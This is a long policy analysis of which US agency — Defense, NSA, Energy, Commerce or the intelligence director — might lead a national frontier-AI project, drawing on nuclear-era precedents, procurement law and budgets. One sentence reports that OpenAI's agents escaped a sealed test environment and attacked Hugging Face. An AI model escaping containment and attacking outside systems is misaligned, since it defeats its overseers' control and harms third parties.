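The most recent large case is Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine effort that some supporters of a national AI programme want to copy. Health officials proposed it in the spring of 2020, and the health and defence departments ran it together. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug-company executive, was its chief adviser, and Gustave Perna, an Army general, was its chief operating officer. The health department provided scientific expertise and most of the money, and the military provided experience in contracts and logistics.

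The government spread more than $10 billion over six vaccine candidates because nobody knew which would work. Companies developed and made the vaccines, some with public money for their trials. Pfizer took only an advance order worth nearly $2 billion, which depended on its vaccine being approved. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020.

Operation Warp Speed would mostly not count as government-led under the definition used here for AI projects. The government got its doses and decided who received them first, but it did not acquire the vaccine designs, and companies like Pfizer could start or stop their own work. An AI programme that copied it closely would pay several laboratories and buy access to what they produced, but the laboratories would keep the model weights.

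### The Soviet atomic project

Soviet physicists under Igor Kurchatov had been working on a bomb since 1943, with modest support. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a Special Committee to speed up the work and made Beria its chairman.

Beria could give the project labour, intelligence and equipment that no scientist or factory manager could. Prisoners from the labour camps built its plants and its closed towns, and police troops guarded the sites. Soviet spies had supplied detailed descriptions of the American bomb, and Beria decided which physicists could see them. He could also order any ministry to deliver scarce equipment. CIA analysts estimated in 1950 that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the project, most of them in uranium mines.

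Beria left the science and the management of the factories to others. Kurchatov directed the research, and Yuli Khariton ran the laboratory that designed the weapon. Boris Vannikov, who had run wartime munitions production, headed a new body that managed the plants, and the industrial ministries made the equipment. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist on the committee, complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa soon left the project, and the others tested a bomb in August 1949.

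Beria clearly had primary control of the Soviet atomic project, subject to Stalin, but the case is a weaker precedent for leadership by an intelligence agency than it first looks. He gave up his post as head of the police ministry around the start of 1946 and ran the project for the next seven years as a deputy head of the Soviet government. The police provided labour, guards and stolen documents, but the project belonged to the state as a whole. After Beria's arrest in 1953, his successors gave it to a new industrial ministry.

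No American intelligence chief has power over the economy comparable to Beria's. Jay Clayton's two posts are superficially similar, since he oversees the intelligence agencies and chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, but he cannot order Nvidia to send its chips to a federal laboratory. An American official would need the president's personal backing and control over industrial supply to do what Beria did, and a defence secretary or White House aide could get those as easily as a spy chief could.

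### What these cases have in common

In most cases, armies and civilian agencies led large construction projects, while American intelligence agencies led secret systems for their own use.

| Project | Who had primary control | Main users of the result | Secret at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from late 1942 | Army | Armed forces | Yes |
| US nuclear weapons, from 1947 | Atomic Energy Commission | Armed forces | Mostly |
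| Apollo | NASA | NASA | No |
| CORONA | CIA and Air Force together | Intelligence analysts and military planners | Yes |
| ARPANET | ARPA | Researchers funded by ARPA | No |
| Operation Warp Speed | Companies for most development; health and defence departments for purchase and distribution | The public | No |
| Soviet bomb | Special Committee under Beria | Armed forces | Yes |

Secrecy alone does not put an intelligence agency in charge. The Manhattan Project was so secret that many of its workers learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima, yet the Army ran it. CORONA and the U-2 were tools for the CIA's own work, as was the ship it commissioned in the early 1970s to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor. The ship was large and expensive, which suggests that intelligence agencies can manage big engineering projects when they want the product for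 themselves.

This evidence is thin, though, because the cases are few, they are famous partly because they succeeded, and there may be secret programmes unknown outside the government. It is also unclear whether frontier AI counts as a system for the NSA's own use. An official who thinks of it as a way to break codes, attack networks and read intercepted messages would say it does. But if the same model will also design weapons, run supply chains and do scientific research, the NSA is just one of many users, and CORONA is a poor guide to who would lead the project.

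A second explanation, which fits the cases at least as well, is that control tended to go to whoever could supply what the project lacked at the time. The bomb project needed factories in 1942, and the Army could build them. CORONA needed secrecy, which the CIA had managed with the U-2. ARPANET needed funding and someone to bring the universities together, and ARPA was already paying for their computers. Levin and Maas offer a way to think about when this need changes. They argue that money cannot do much for a technology until its theory is advanced enough to divide the remaining work into separate engineering problems, which many teams can tackle at once. A government that had spent 40% of GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942 the theory was ready, and at about that point the Army took over from the scientists.

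If this is right, the agency most likely to lead an AI project is the one that can provide what the companies cannot get for themselves, which might be electricity, protection from foreign spies, or legal authority over each other's chips. The companies already have the researchers and are already building the data centres. No federal agency has an advantage in AI comparable to the one the Corps of Engineers had in construction in 1942.

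Levin and Maas also use this history to estimate the cost of a national effort. Like Chessen and Martell, they start from the roughly 0.4% of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took. Scientific projects with less at stake cost far less. The Human Genome Project spent the equivalent of $400 million a year, and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, averaged about $475 million a year during construction. Levin and Maas conclude that governments spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project and Apollo only when they see a strategic need, so a government that wanted AGI for strategic reasons would probably spend closer to that scale.

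### Whether AI is like the bomb

Much of this reasoning relies on a comparison with the Manhattan Project that several writers think is wrong. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the security-policy site War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) examines the many claims that AI resembles nuclear weapons and finds serious differences in who controls the two technologies and how safely anyone can contain them.

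Only the president can order the launch of American nuclear weapons, but the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model. Gibbons points out that voters elect the president, whereas AI executives answer to investors. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* considers private ownership the crucial difference, since the US government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it. Daniel Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, agrees that the comparison soon fails, because the main developers, the patents and the investment in AI are all private. Poneman was deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014 and wants his old department to have a large role in AI, so he had some reason to play down the difference.

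The objection is strong. DuPont was also a private company, but it had no bomb programme of its own when Groves approached it, so it had nothing to lose by working on his terms. OpenAI and Google already have AI products, customers and shareholders, so the government would have to buy them out, force them or offer them something they wanted.

The need for public money has also become a weaker reason for the state to step in. In 2020, Levin and Maas pictured a national effort ten to a hundred times larger than any existing AI project and effectively beyond the means of private companies. At the time, no AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year. Private spending has since grown so much that a government would struggle to outspend the companies by anything close to that margin.

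But Mint goes too far in claiming that the government understood exactly what science it was dealing with. Enrico Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, and Groves later spent hundreds of millions of dollars on processes that nobody had proved would work. Roosevelt's officials were willing to fund a technology they did not fully understand, and their successors might be too.

The nuclear programme also involved commercial interests. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (the Arabic version of a Financial Times column), cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked hard to sustain the government's fears so that the spending would continue. Tooze still regards AI as different because businessmen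 with large conflicts of interest now play the leading role that scientists, soldiers and civil servants played in the nuclear programme.

Gibbons notes that the military takes elaborate precautions to keep nuclear weapons in its own hands, while AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. The companies have withheld a few models, but they cannot withhold all of them and stay in business. A secret national project would therefore have to take a valuable product off the market, which would be very expensive and unpopular, or build a separate, more powerful model that the public never sees. The second option is easier to imagine, and it is roughly how the government has long treated satellites and codebreaking, which have both civilian and secret versions.

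The government also has less reason to take over development when it can buy the product. It could not buy an atomic bomb in 1942, but the Pentagon can buy access to an AI model and may be satisfied with that.

A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to build large plants to produce uranium or plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that trained models are software, which can be copied, so their spread is much harder to prevent. Gibbons adds that AI systems may escape by themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they left a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

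AI models are easy to copy, which makes a lasting American monopoly less likely and so reduces the benefit of winning a race. Easy copying also makes a finished model simple for the government to acquire. It needs a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them, whereas taking over plutonium production would have required DuPont's engineers and an enormous site. The easier the weights are to steal, the stronger the case for bringing in the security agencies early.

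AI Frontiers argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude weapon changes its position in the world, whereas AI becomes useful gradually. Groves had a clear goal and could stop when he reached it. The head of an AI project would always have a better model to build next, so the temporary wartime command that suited the bomb might suit AI badly. Congress might prefer a permanent agency, and in peacetime it has more often chosen civilians to run those.

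**The lack of a disaster.** Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне* summarises a Foreign Affairs essay, which argues that public support for AI controls is hard to win because AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn its dangers from theory into fact. That may explain why regulation is slow. The lack of a disaster is less of an obstacle to a national project, because Roosevelt approved the bomb programme three years before Hiroshima, based on scientific reports and a fear of Germany that turned out to be exaggerated.

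Together these objections seriously weaken the case that the government would build frontier AI from scratch in a secret city. They matter less to who would lead a project organized another way. Poneman thinks the useful part of the Manhattan Project is its method, in which private companies did the work under federal supervision. The Energy Department still runs its laboratories that way, with rules for protecting secrets that go back to 1946. Levin and Maas argue that an AI project would not have to gather its scientists in one place, since computing can be spread across the country, and that a government could support private companies in secret. An agency could lead such a project with little more than a contract and the right to stop the work.

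The comparison with the Manhattan Project may also influence officials' choices even if it is wrong. Gibbons reports that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and Tooze notes that the White House has linked its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. Officials who make this comparison will be inclined to look for a general or a national laboratory to lead an AI project.

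## The laws and money that decide which agency is in charge

No American law names an agency to run a government AI project. The president holds most of the relevant powers and divides them among departments, so which agency led would depend partly on which powers he used. The Defense Department has the largest budget and the most experience buying technology from private companies. But the Commerce Department controls more of what an AI project would need than the little attention it gets in these debates suggests.

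### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what they allow. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other work. Title III lets him use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production needed for national defence. Title VII contains definitions and some smaller powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements with industry.

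Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divides the powers in Title I of the Defense Production Act among departments by type of goods. The Energy Department handles energy, the Department of Health and Human Services handles medical supplies, and other departments handle food, water and civil transport. The Commerce Department handles everything else, including chips, servers and cooling equipment.

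The Defense Department gets its influence from another part of the same order. Before any department can use Title I for a programme, an official must determine in writing that national defence requires it. The Secretary of Defense makes that decision for military and space programmes, the Secretary of Energy for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for the rest. Commerce also allows the Defense Department to place priority orders itself. Most of these carry a "DO" rating, which puts them ahead of commercial orders. A "DX" rating puts them ahead of DO orders too, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant one, and they reserve it for a few programmes, such as the Columbia-class missile submarines. The US-China commission wanted a DX rating for its AI project. A civilian agency could run a project with that rating, but it would depend on the Defense Department's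 leaders to grant it.

It is doubtful that the act could force an unwilling company to train a model, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading might allow it. Under that reading, the president could compel AI companies to accept contracts and control the supply of computing so tightly that nobody outside the project could attempt a frontier training run. She adds that this use of the act is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

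Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. OpenAI could argue that it sells access to finished models and has never sold model weights. That argument would be much weaker for a company that had already agreed to train a model for the military. Wilfully disobeying a valid order is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

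The president could take chips away from other buyers by controlling their distribution in the civilian market, but he would first have to find that they are scarce and essential to defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, he would also have to find that the government cannot otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced AI chips might well pass this test. The power to allocate them would come close to a power to stop private AI training, and the 2012 order would give it to the Secretary of Commerce.

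The act does not let the government take over a company. It once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Spencer Ackerman's idea of using the act to nationalise AI companies would therefore need new legislation.

Title III of the Defense Production Act mostly empowers the Defense Department. The defence secretary manages its fund, although the Congressional Research Service notes that this is an accounting job that does not necessarily include deciding how to spend the money. In October 2026 President Trump used Title III to support oil production and refining. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that he authorised the Secretary of War to make the purchases and waived some of the statute's usual requirements. He could do something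 similar for data centres or the power stations that supply them.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. An earlier law moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and the stopgap funding law that Congress passed in September moved it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The act lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, but work under existing ones continues, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

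A House bill would renew the act until September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The new limit would be a modest obstacle to an AI project, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

The section on voluntary agreements is permanent. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement. Rival AI companies would want that protection before they pooled their chips and researchers in a government-led consortium.

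### Secrecy laws

Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A model that a company trains with its own money does not qualify. Once the company signs a classified contract, however, the government can decide which employees may work on that contract and where. The Director of National Intelligence sets the standards for security clearances, and the Defense Department inspects most contractors' classified sites, including those of many contractors that work for other agencies. Both would therefore have some influence over a secret project led by a civilian agency.

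The Atomic Energy Act goes much further than ordinary classification. It covers data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. The Energy Department administers these rules.

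As written, the law does not cover an AI model just because it is powerful or dangerous, since its weights are not data about nuclear weapons. The law probably would cover a model trained on secret warhead designs, as well as an accurate weapon design that a model produced. Congress could extend the same treatment to frontier models in general, which would give the department that administered the new rules authority over every private laboratory. The Energy Department would be the obvious choice, since it already has the staff and procedures.

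Such a law would face a constitutional challenge. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeals court decided whether "born secret" rules are compatible with free speech.

A 1951 law also lets the government keep inventions secret. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies, and if the head of one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. But these orders apply to inventions in patent applications, and AI companies usually protect their weights and training methods as trade secrets. A secrecy order also would not give the government a copy of a model.

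### Contracts

If the government hired a company to build a model, the agency that signed the contract would have the best claim to lead. Federal contracts normally let the government suspend the work, or end it for its own convenience and pay for what the company has done. An agency that also required the company to deliver the model weights would have both power over the work and possession of the model, which together would make the project government-led. The Pentagon's current purchases differ because a company that developed its software at its own expense usually sells only a licence to use it.

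Several agencies, including the Defense, Energy and health departments and NASA, can also use "other-transaction agreements", which are exempt from most procurement rules. The government and the company can negotiate who owns the resulting technology, which attracts companies that would refuse the standard terms. The Defense Department uses these agreements most. If a prototype succeeds, it can often move to full production without another competition. It used one in July 2025 to hire Anthropic for up to $200 million.

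An agency would have stronger control over one of its own contractor-run laboratories than over a company's data centre, but it would first have to bring the researchers into the laboratory.

### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

The Defense Department's relationship with Anthropic broke down in early 2026 over who could set limits on the use of Claude, the company's AI models. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's side from its court filings. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. That September it insisted that the models be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all but two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

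In late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the department had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove the two restrictions. He called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

The department carried out the threat to label Anthropic a risk. On 4 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company two notices, each based on a different procurement law. One law applies only to the Defense Department and the armed services, while the other lets the head of any executive agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases. The department began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

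Anthropic challenged the notices in separate courts, with different results:

- In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under the defence-only law. She ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation made under the government-wide law, by two votes to one.

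ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work the contract allowed. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that its motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

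The case may not be over. The panel delayed the effect of its ruling, and on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

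The dispute is evidence of the Defense Department's power as a customer, which is different from the power to lead an AI project. Hegseth could stop his department and its contractors from using Claude for military work, but he could not stop Anthropic from training its next model, and he did not get a copy of the weights. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

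The dispute's implications for the Defense Production Act are less clear. The department may have decided that compulsion would fail in court, or it may not have needed Claude, because OpenAI, Google and xAI had similar contracts. If a single company had the first AIR-10 and refused to sell it on the Pentagon's terms, the department would have no other supplier and would be much more tempted to use compulsion.

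The appeals court's ruling could also make the Pentagon less willing to depend on companies. The majority treated a company's continuing control over how its model behaves as a risk in itself, and Anthropic argues that this reasoning could apply to every government contractor. A defence secretary who shares the majority's concern has a reason to demand the model's weights, or to want a model built by his own department.

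### Buying or seizing a company

A federal agency cannot normally buy a company and run it as an arm of the government without specific authorisation from Congress, which would probably name the department in charge. Smaller stakes have gone to whichever department already had a programme that could pay for them. Commerce acquired the government's stake in Intel by converting chip subsidies into shares, while the Defense Department invested in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. If officials used Title III money to buy into an AI company, the Defense Department would therefore be the most likely shareholder.

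The government could also seize a company, but the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading AI developer. The president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it.

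The Court mentioned two laws that allowed seizures, under conditions that Truman had not met. One was the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, which expired the following year. The other, part of the military draft law, is still in force. It lets the president order goods that Congress has approved for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. Its wording favours the Defense Department and the Energy Department, which inherited the commission's weapons work. But Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, and no court has decided whether a trained model counts as an "article" or a data centre as a "plant".

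### Public budgets and private spending

The Defense Department's budget is about nine times as large as the whole intelligence budget and about 20 times the Energy Department's. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the president's request under the main defence bill at $1.073 trillion. The president requested about $115 billion for intelligence in fiscal 2026, about $82 billion of it for the national programme and the rest for military intelligence. The Energy Department has recently received about $50 billion a year, roughly half of it for the National Nuclear Security Administration.

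Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend several times as much on buildings and equipment in 2026 as the intelligence and energy budgets combined. After their first-quarter earnings, the four companies expected to spend about $725 billion in total, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported. That was 77% more than in 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

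Some of this money pays for Amazon's warehouses, and many of the data centres will run ordinary business software rather than frontier AI. But the total also leaves out spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, except where they rent computing from the four companies. Even if only half of the $725 billion were for AI, it would be more than three times the intelligence budget.

### What a $50 billion programme would take

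Suppose the president wanted to spend $50 billion on an AI project in one year, about half of Chessen and Martell's figure for a modern Apollo programme.

| Budget | Annual amount | Share that $50 billion would take |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 2027 request | $1,073 billion | 4.7% |
| All intelligence programmes, 2026 request | About $115 billion | 43% |
| National intelligence programme alone, 2026 request | About $82 billion | 61% |
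| Energy Department, recent years | About $50 billion | 100% |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 plans | About $725 billion | 7% |

The budgets come from different years, and they overlap because Congress hides much of the intelligence money in the defence bill. But the differences between departments are too large for either to matter.

Every department would need Congress to approve most of the money. The Defense Department could start with the least help from Congress. Recent defence bills have let it transfer about $6 billion a year between accounts for urgent needs, which would cover about the first six weeks of a programme costing $50 billion a year. The Energy Department would have to give up everything else it does, including maintaining nuclear warheads, or persuade Congress to double its budget. The intelligence agencies would also need a new appropriation. The NSA's budget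 is secret, but it requested $10.8 billion for 2013, according to leaked documents, so a project of this size would probably cost far more than everything else the agency does.

A $50 billion request would not be unusual for the Pentagon. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the administration asked for $53.6 billion for drones alone in fiscal 2027. But that money was part of a separate $350 billion request, which Republicans would have to pass without Democratic votes, and Democrats take over both chambers in January. Democrats have also promised to closely scrutinize the Pentagon's contracts and investments.

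Even the Defense Department's head start depends on Congress passing a normal budget. The stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December bars the department from spending the money on new programmes or multiyear contracts, unless the law makes an exception, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. The election has raised the risk that a similar law will fund the department for the whole year, according to Legal 500. That would probably delay a new AI project unless Congress wrote in an exception.

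The four companies will spend $50 billion in about 25 days if they keep to their plans. The government would therefore get more for its money by paying for control of a training run a company was already financing. For a few billion dollars, it might buy the right to stop the run and to receive a copy of the weights. Commerce or the Energy Department could then afford to lead the project, and the Defense Department's larger budget would be a much smaller advantage.

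## Defence and intelligence agencies as leaders

Forecasters questioned by Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave a 46% chance that a military or intelligence body would control a government-led project. That figure covers three different candidates. The Defense Department has long experience of paying companies to build complicated systems. The NSA understands computing better, but its known programmes are much smaller. The Director of National Intelligence has a senior title but little direct power over staff or money, although the current director also chairs the president's task force on AI.

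### The Defense Department

Almost every part of the armed forces could use a powerful general-purpose model, whether to plan operations, design weapons, move supplies or attack enemy networks. The department could therefore justify an AI project under its existing mission.

The US Defense Department's main strength is buying. It spends more than $400 billion a year on contracts, more than the rest of the federal government combined. It can hire rival companies to attempt the same job, pay them in stages and drop the ones that fall behind. For urgent work it has sometimes set up a separate office under one strong manager. The Navy created one in 1955 to put nuclear missiles on submarines, with Lockheed as the missile's main contractor. A submerged submarine fired the first Polaris missile less than five years later. In May 2025 President Trump chose a similar arrangement for Golden Dome,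 a planned missile shield, with a Space Force general in charge, and he could do the same for AI.

The department's ordinary purchasing system is much slower. The department chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001 and did not approve full-rate production until 2024. If companies are a year or two away from AIR-10, a project on a similar schedule would finish long after them. The department's experience with contracts is therefore an advantage only if its leaders bypass the normal process, which would probably require the president's backing.

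DARPA, the department's best-known research agency, is unlikely to lead the whole project. It spends about $4 billion a year and has no laboratories. Roughly a hundred programme managers, most of whom stay only a few years, pay universities and companies to try risky ideas. This model suits early research better than running a huge data centre, and DARPA usually passes successful projects to someone else, as it did with ARPANET. It might pay for new training methods while another office ran the main project.

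The department is weaker in staff and computing. It employs tens of thousands of scientists and engineers, but probably few of them have worked on a frontier training run, because companies have carried out almost all of those. It runs five supercomputing centres for its own researchers, but the government's fastest machines belong to the Energy Department. The Defence Department can offer guarded land. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to propose data centres on five of its bases. A company could build and operate a cluster there while an officer decided what to train on it.

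Congress is also used to giving the department what it asks for. It has passed a defence policy bill every year since 1961, and the one for fiscal 2026 passed by 312 votes to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate. Once an AI project was in the bill, a member who wanted to stop it would have to vote against soldiers' pay too. But this support is for defence in general, and committees often cut individual programmes. The new Democratic majorities also have less reason than the old Republican ones to trust this administration with a new programme.

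No law prevents the department from training a frontier model. The main legal limits are on how it could use one. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, for example, generally bars soldiers from enforcing civilian law. If the model proved most valuable in medicine or business, it would fit badly in a military department, and Congress might move the project to civilians, as it did with atomic energy in 1946.

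### The National Security Agency

The NSA has a longer history with advanced computing than most of the government. In 1962 IBM delivered Harvest, a computer built for the agency's codebreakers, and the NSA still employs many mathematicians and computer scientists. All its staff have security clearances, and it already defends the government's most sensitive networks against the foreign spies who would try to steal model weights.

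The NSA's public work on AI is mostly advice on security. General Paul Nakasone, then the director, announced an AI Security Center in September 2023. According to Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023), he put it inside an existing NSA office that helps defence companies protect themselves against countries such as China and Russia. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board the following year. The NSA's list of AI releases includes guidance on data security that the centre published in May 2025. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence, warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which gives it some of the same abilities without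 anyone stealing the weights.

None of this involves building a frontier model. The NSA may be training models in secret, in which case outsiders will underestimate it. But a frontier training run would need enormous amounts of computing hardware and electricity, and both are hard to hide.

**Testing companies' models.** The executive order of June 2026 involved the NSA more closely in companies' work on AI. It lets the agency's director decide which models are covered frontier models, and it directs the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. Companies can ask for the director's decision while a model is still in development, and they can work with the government to choose which outside partners get the model early.

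The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part in the tests (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted its Astra model, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Even with access to every model, the government might not have acquired any of them. The order does not specify whether "access" means sending questions to a model on the company's servers or holding a copy of its weights. It does make access subject to rules on how the government may use the model and what it may disclose. A reviewer who had to delete the weights after 30 days could not decide how to deploy the model.

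The president has also been reluctant to give reviewers much time. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows 30 and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the NSA and its partners must consult. CBS News reports that Trump called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Since he was worried about a 90-day review in May, he would have to change his mind considerably to let the NSA run the training.

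The government has used stronger methods than the voluntary review. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks the companies complied because resisting would have been worse for them. These episodes gave officials temporary control over deployment. But the Commerce Department administers most export controls, so the NSA could supply the reason for such an order without having the power to issue it.

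**The cryptography findings of December 2026.** AI has since become relevant to cryptography, the NSA's oldest line of work. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the three bodies did not identify the systems involved. They had studied the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat", but they expected criminals and hostile states to get similar AI capabilities and urged government and industry to upgrade their systems faster.

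The NSA sounded more worried in its own advisory of the same day to agencies that use national security systems. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, it called the companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told the agencies to adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once. The two warnings are compatible, since the joint statement concerned the present danger, while the NSA also considered adversaries who store encrypted messages today, hoping to read them later.

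The recommended upgrade may also have weaknesses. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a method that quantum computers could use to attack some of this newer encryption. An expert group that reviews such findings considers the threat largely hypothetical for now.

These discoveries give the NSA a stronger reason to want its own frontier model than it had a year ago. A model that finds weaknesses in codes could help the agency read foreign messages, and a foreign government with a copy could use it to read American ones. The NSA would then want AI for its own work, much as the CIA wanted the CORONA spy satellites.

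But the NSA may be able to get what it wants without running a project. In 1974 IBM researchers designing a national encryption standard found a powerful new way to attack codes. They kept it secret at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish the method until about 1990. The NSA benefited from IBM's research without directing it. In 2026 the AI companies likewise told the government what they had found. The NSA might therefore settle for early warning and a licensed copy of a company's model, which its own staff could adapt for codebreaking. This copy would be a government system, but it would give the NSA no control over the training of the first AIR-10.

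A frontier project would strain the NSA's facilities and budget. The agency's large data centre in Utah, completed in the mid-2010s, was reportedly built for about 65 megawatts of power, while the one that OpenAI and its partners began building in Abilene, Texas, was planned for about 1,200. The NSA also has a mixed record with large contracts. It spent more than $1 billion on Trailblazer, a system for analysing intercepted communications, and abandoned it in 2006.

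Congress has limited the NSA's reach before. In 1984 President Reagan gave the agency a leading role in protecting computers across the government, including some that held unclassified information. Many members of Congress did not want a spy agency setting rules for civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that gave that job to what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The 2026 order moves somewhat in the other direction, since the NSA's director decides which models count and the institute is only consulted, but Congress could reverse that too.

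The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its director would run the project under the Secretary of Defense. It would be more natural for a separate defence office to run the project and the NSA to protect it.

### The Director of National Intelligence

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to make the intelligence agencies work together, but the same law protects the authority of the department heads who oversee most of those agencies.

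It would be hard to start an AI project from this office because the director has limited power to move money. He can shift money between intelligence programmes with the White House budget office's approval, but he needs a department head's consent to take $150 million or more from that department in a single year. A project costing $50 billion a year would spend $150 million in about a day. The director's power to move staff between agencies is also limited.

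The director would have more influence over a project that somebody else ran. When the Defense Department's intelligence agencies make major purchases with national intelligence money, the director and the Secretary of Defense jointly decide whether the work can pass from one stage to the next. If the NSA bought a frontier model this way, the director would share the power to let the project continue. That power is part of primary control, but the NSA's staff and the Secretary of Defense would still make most of the decisions.

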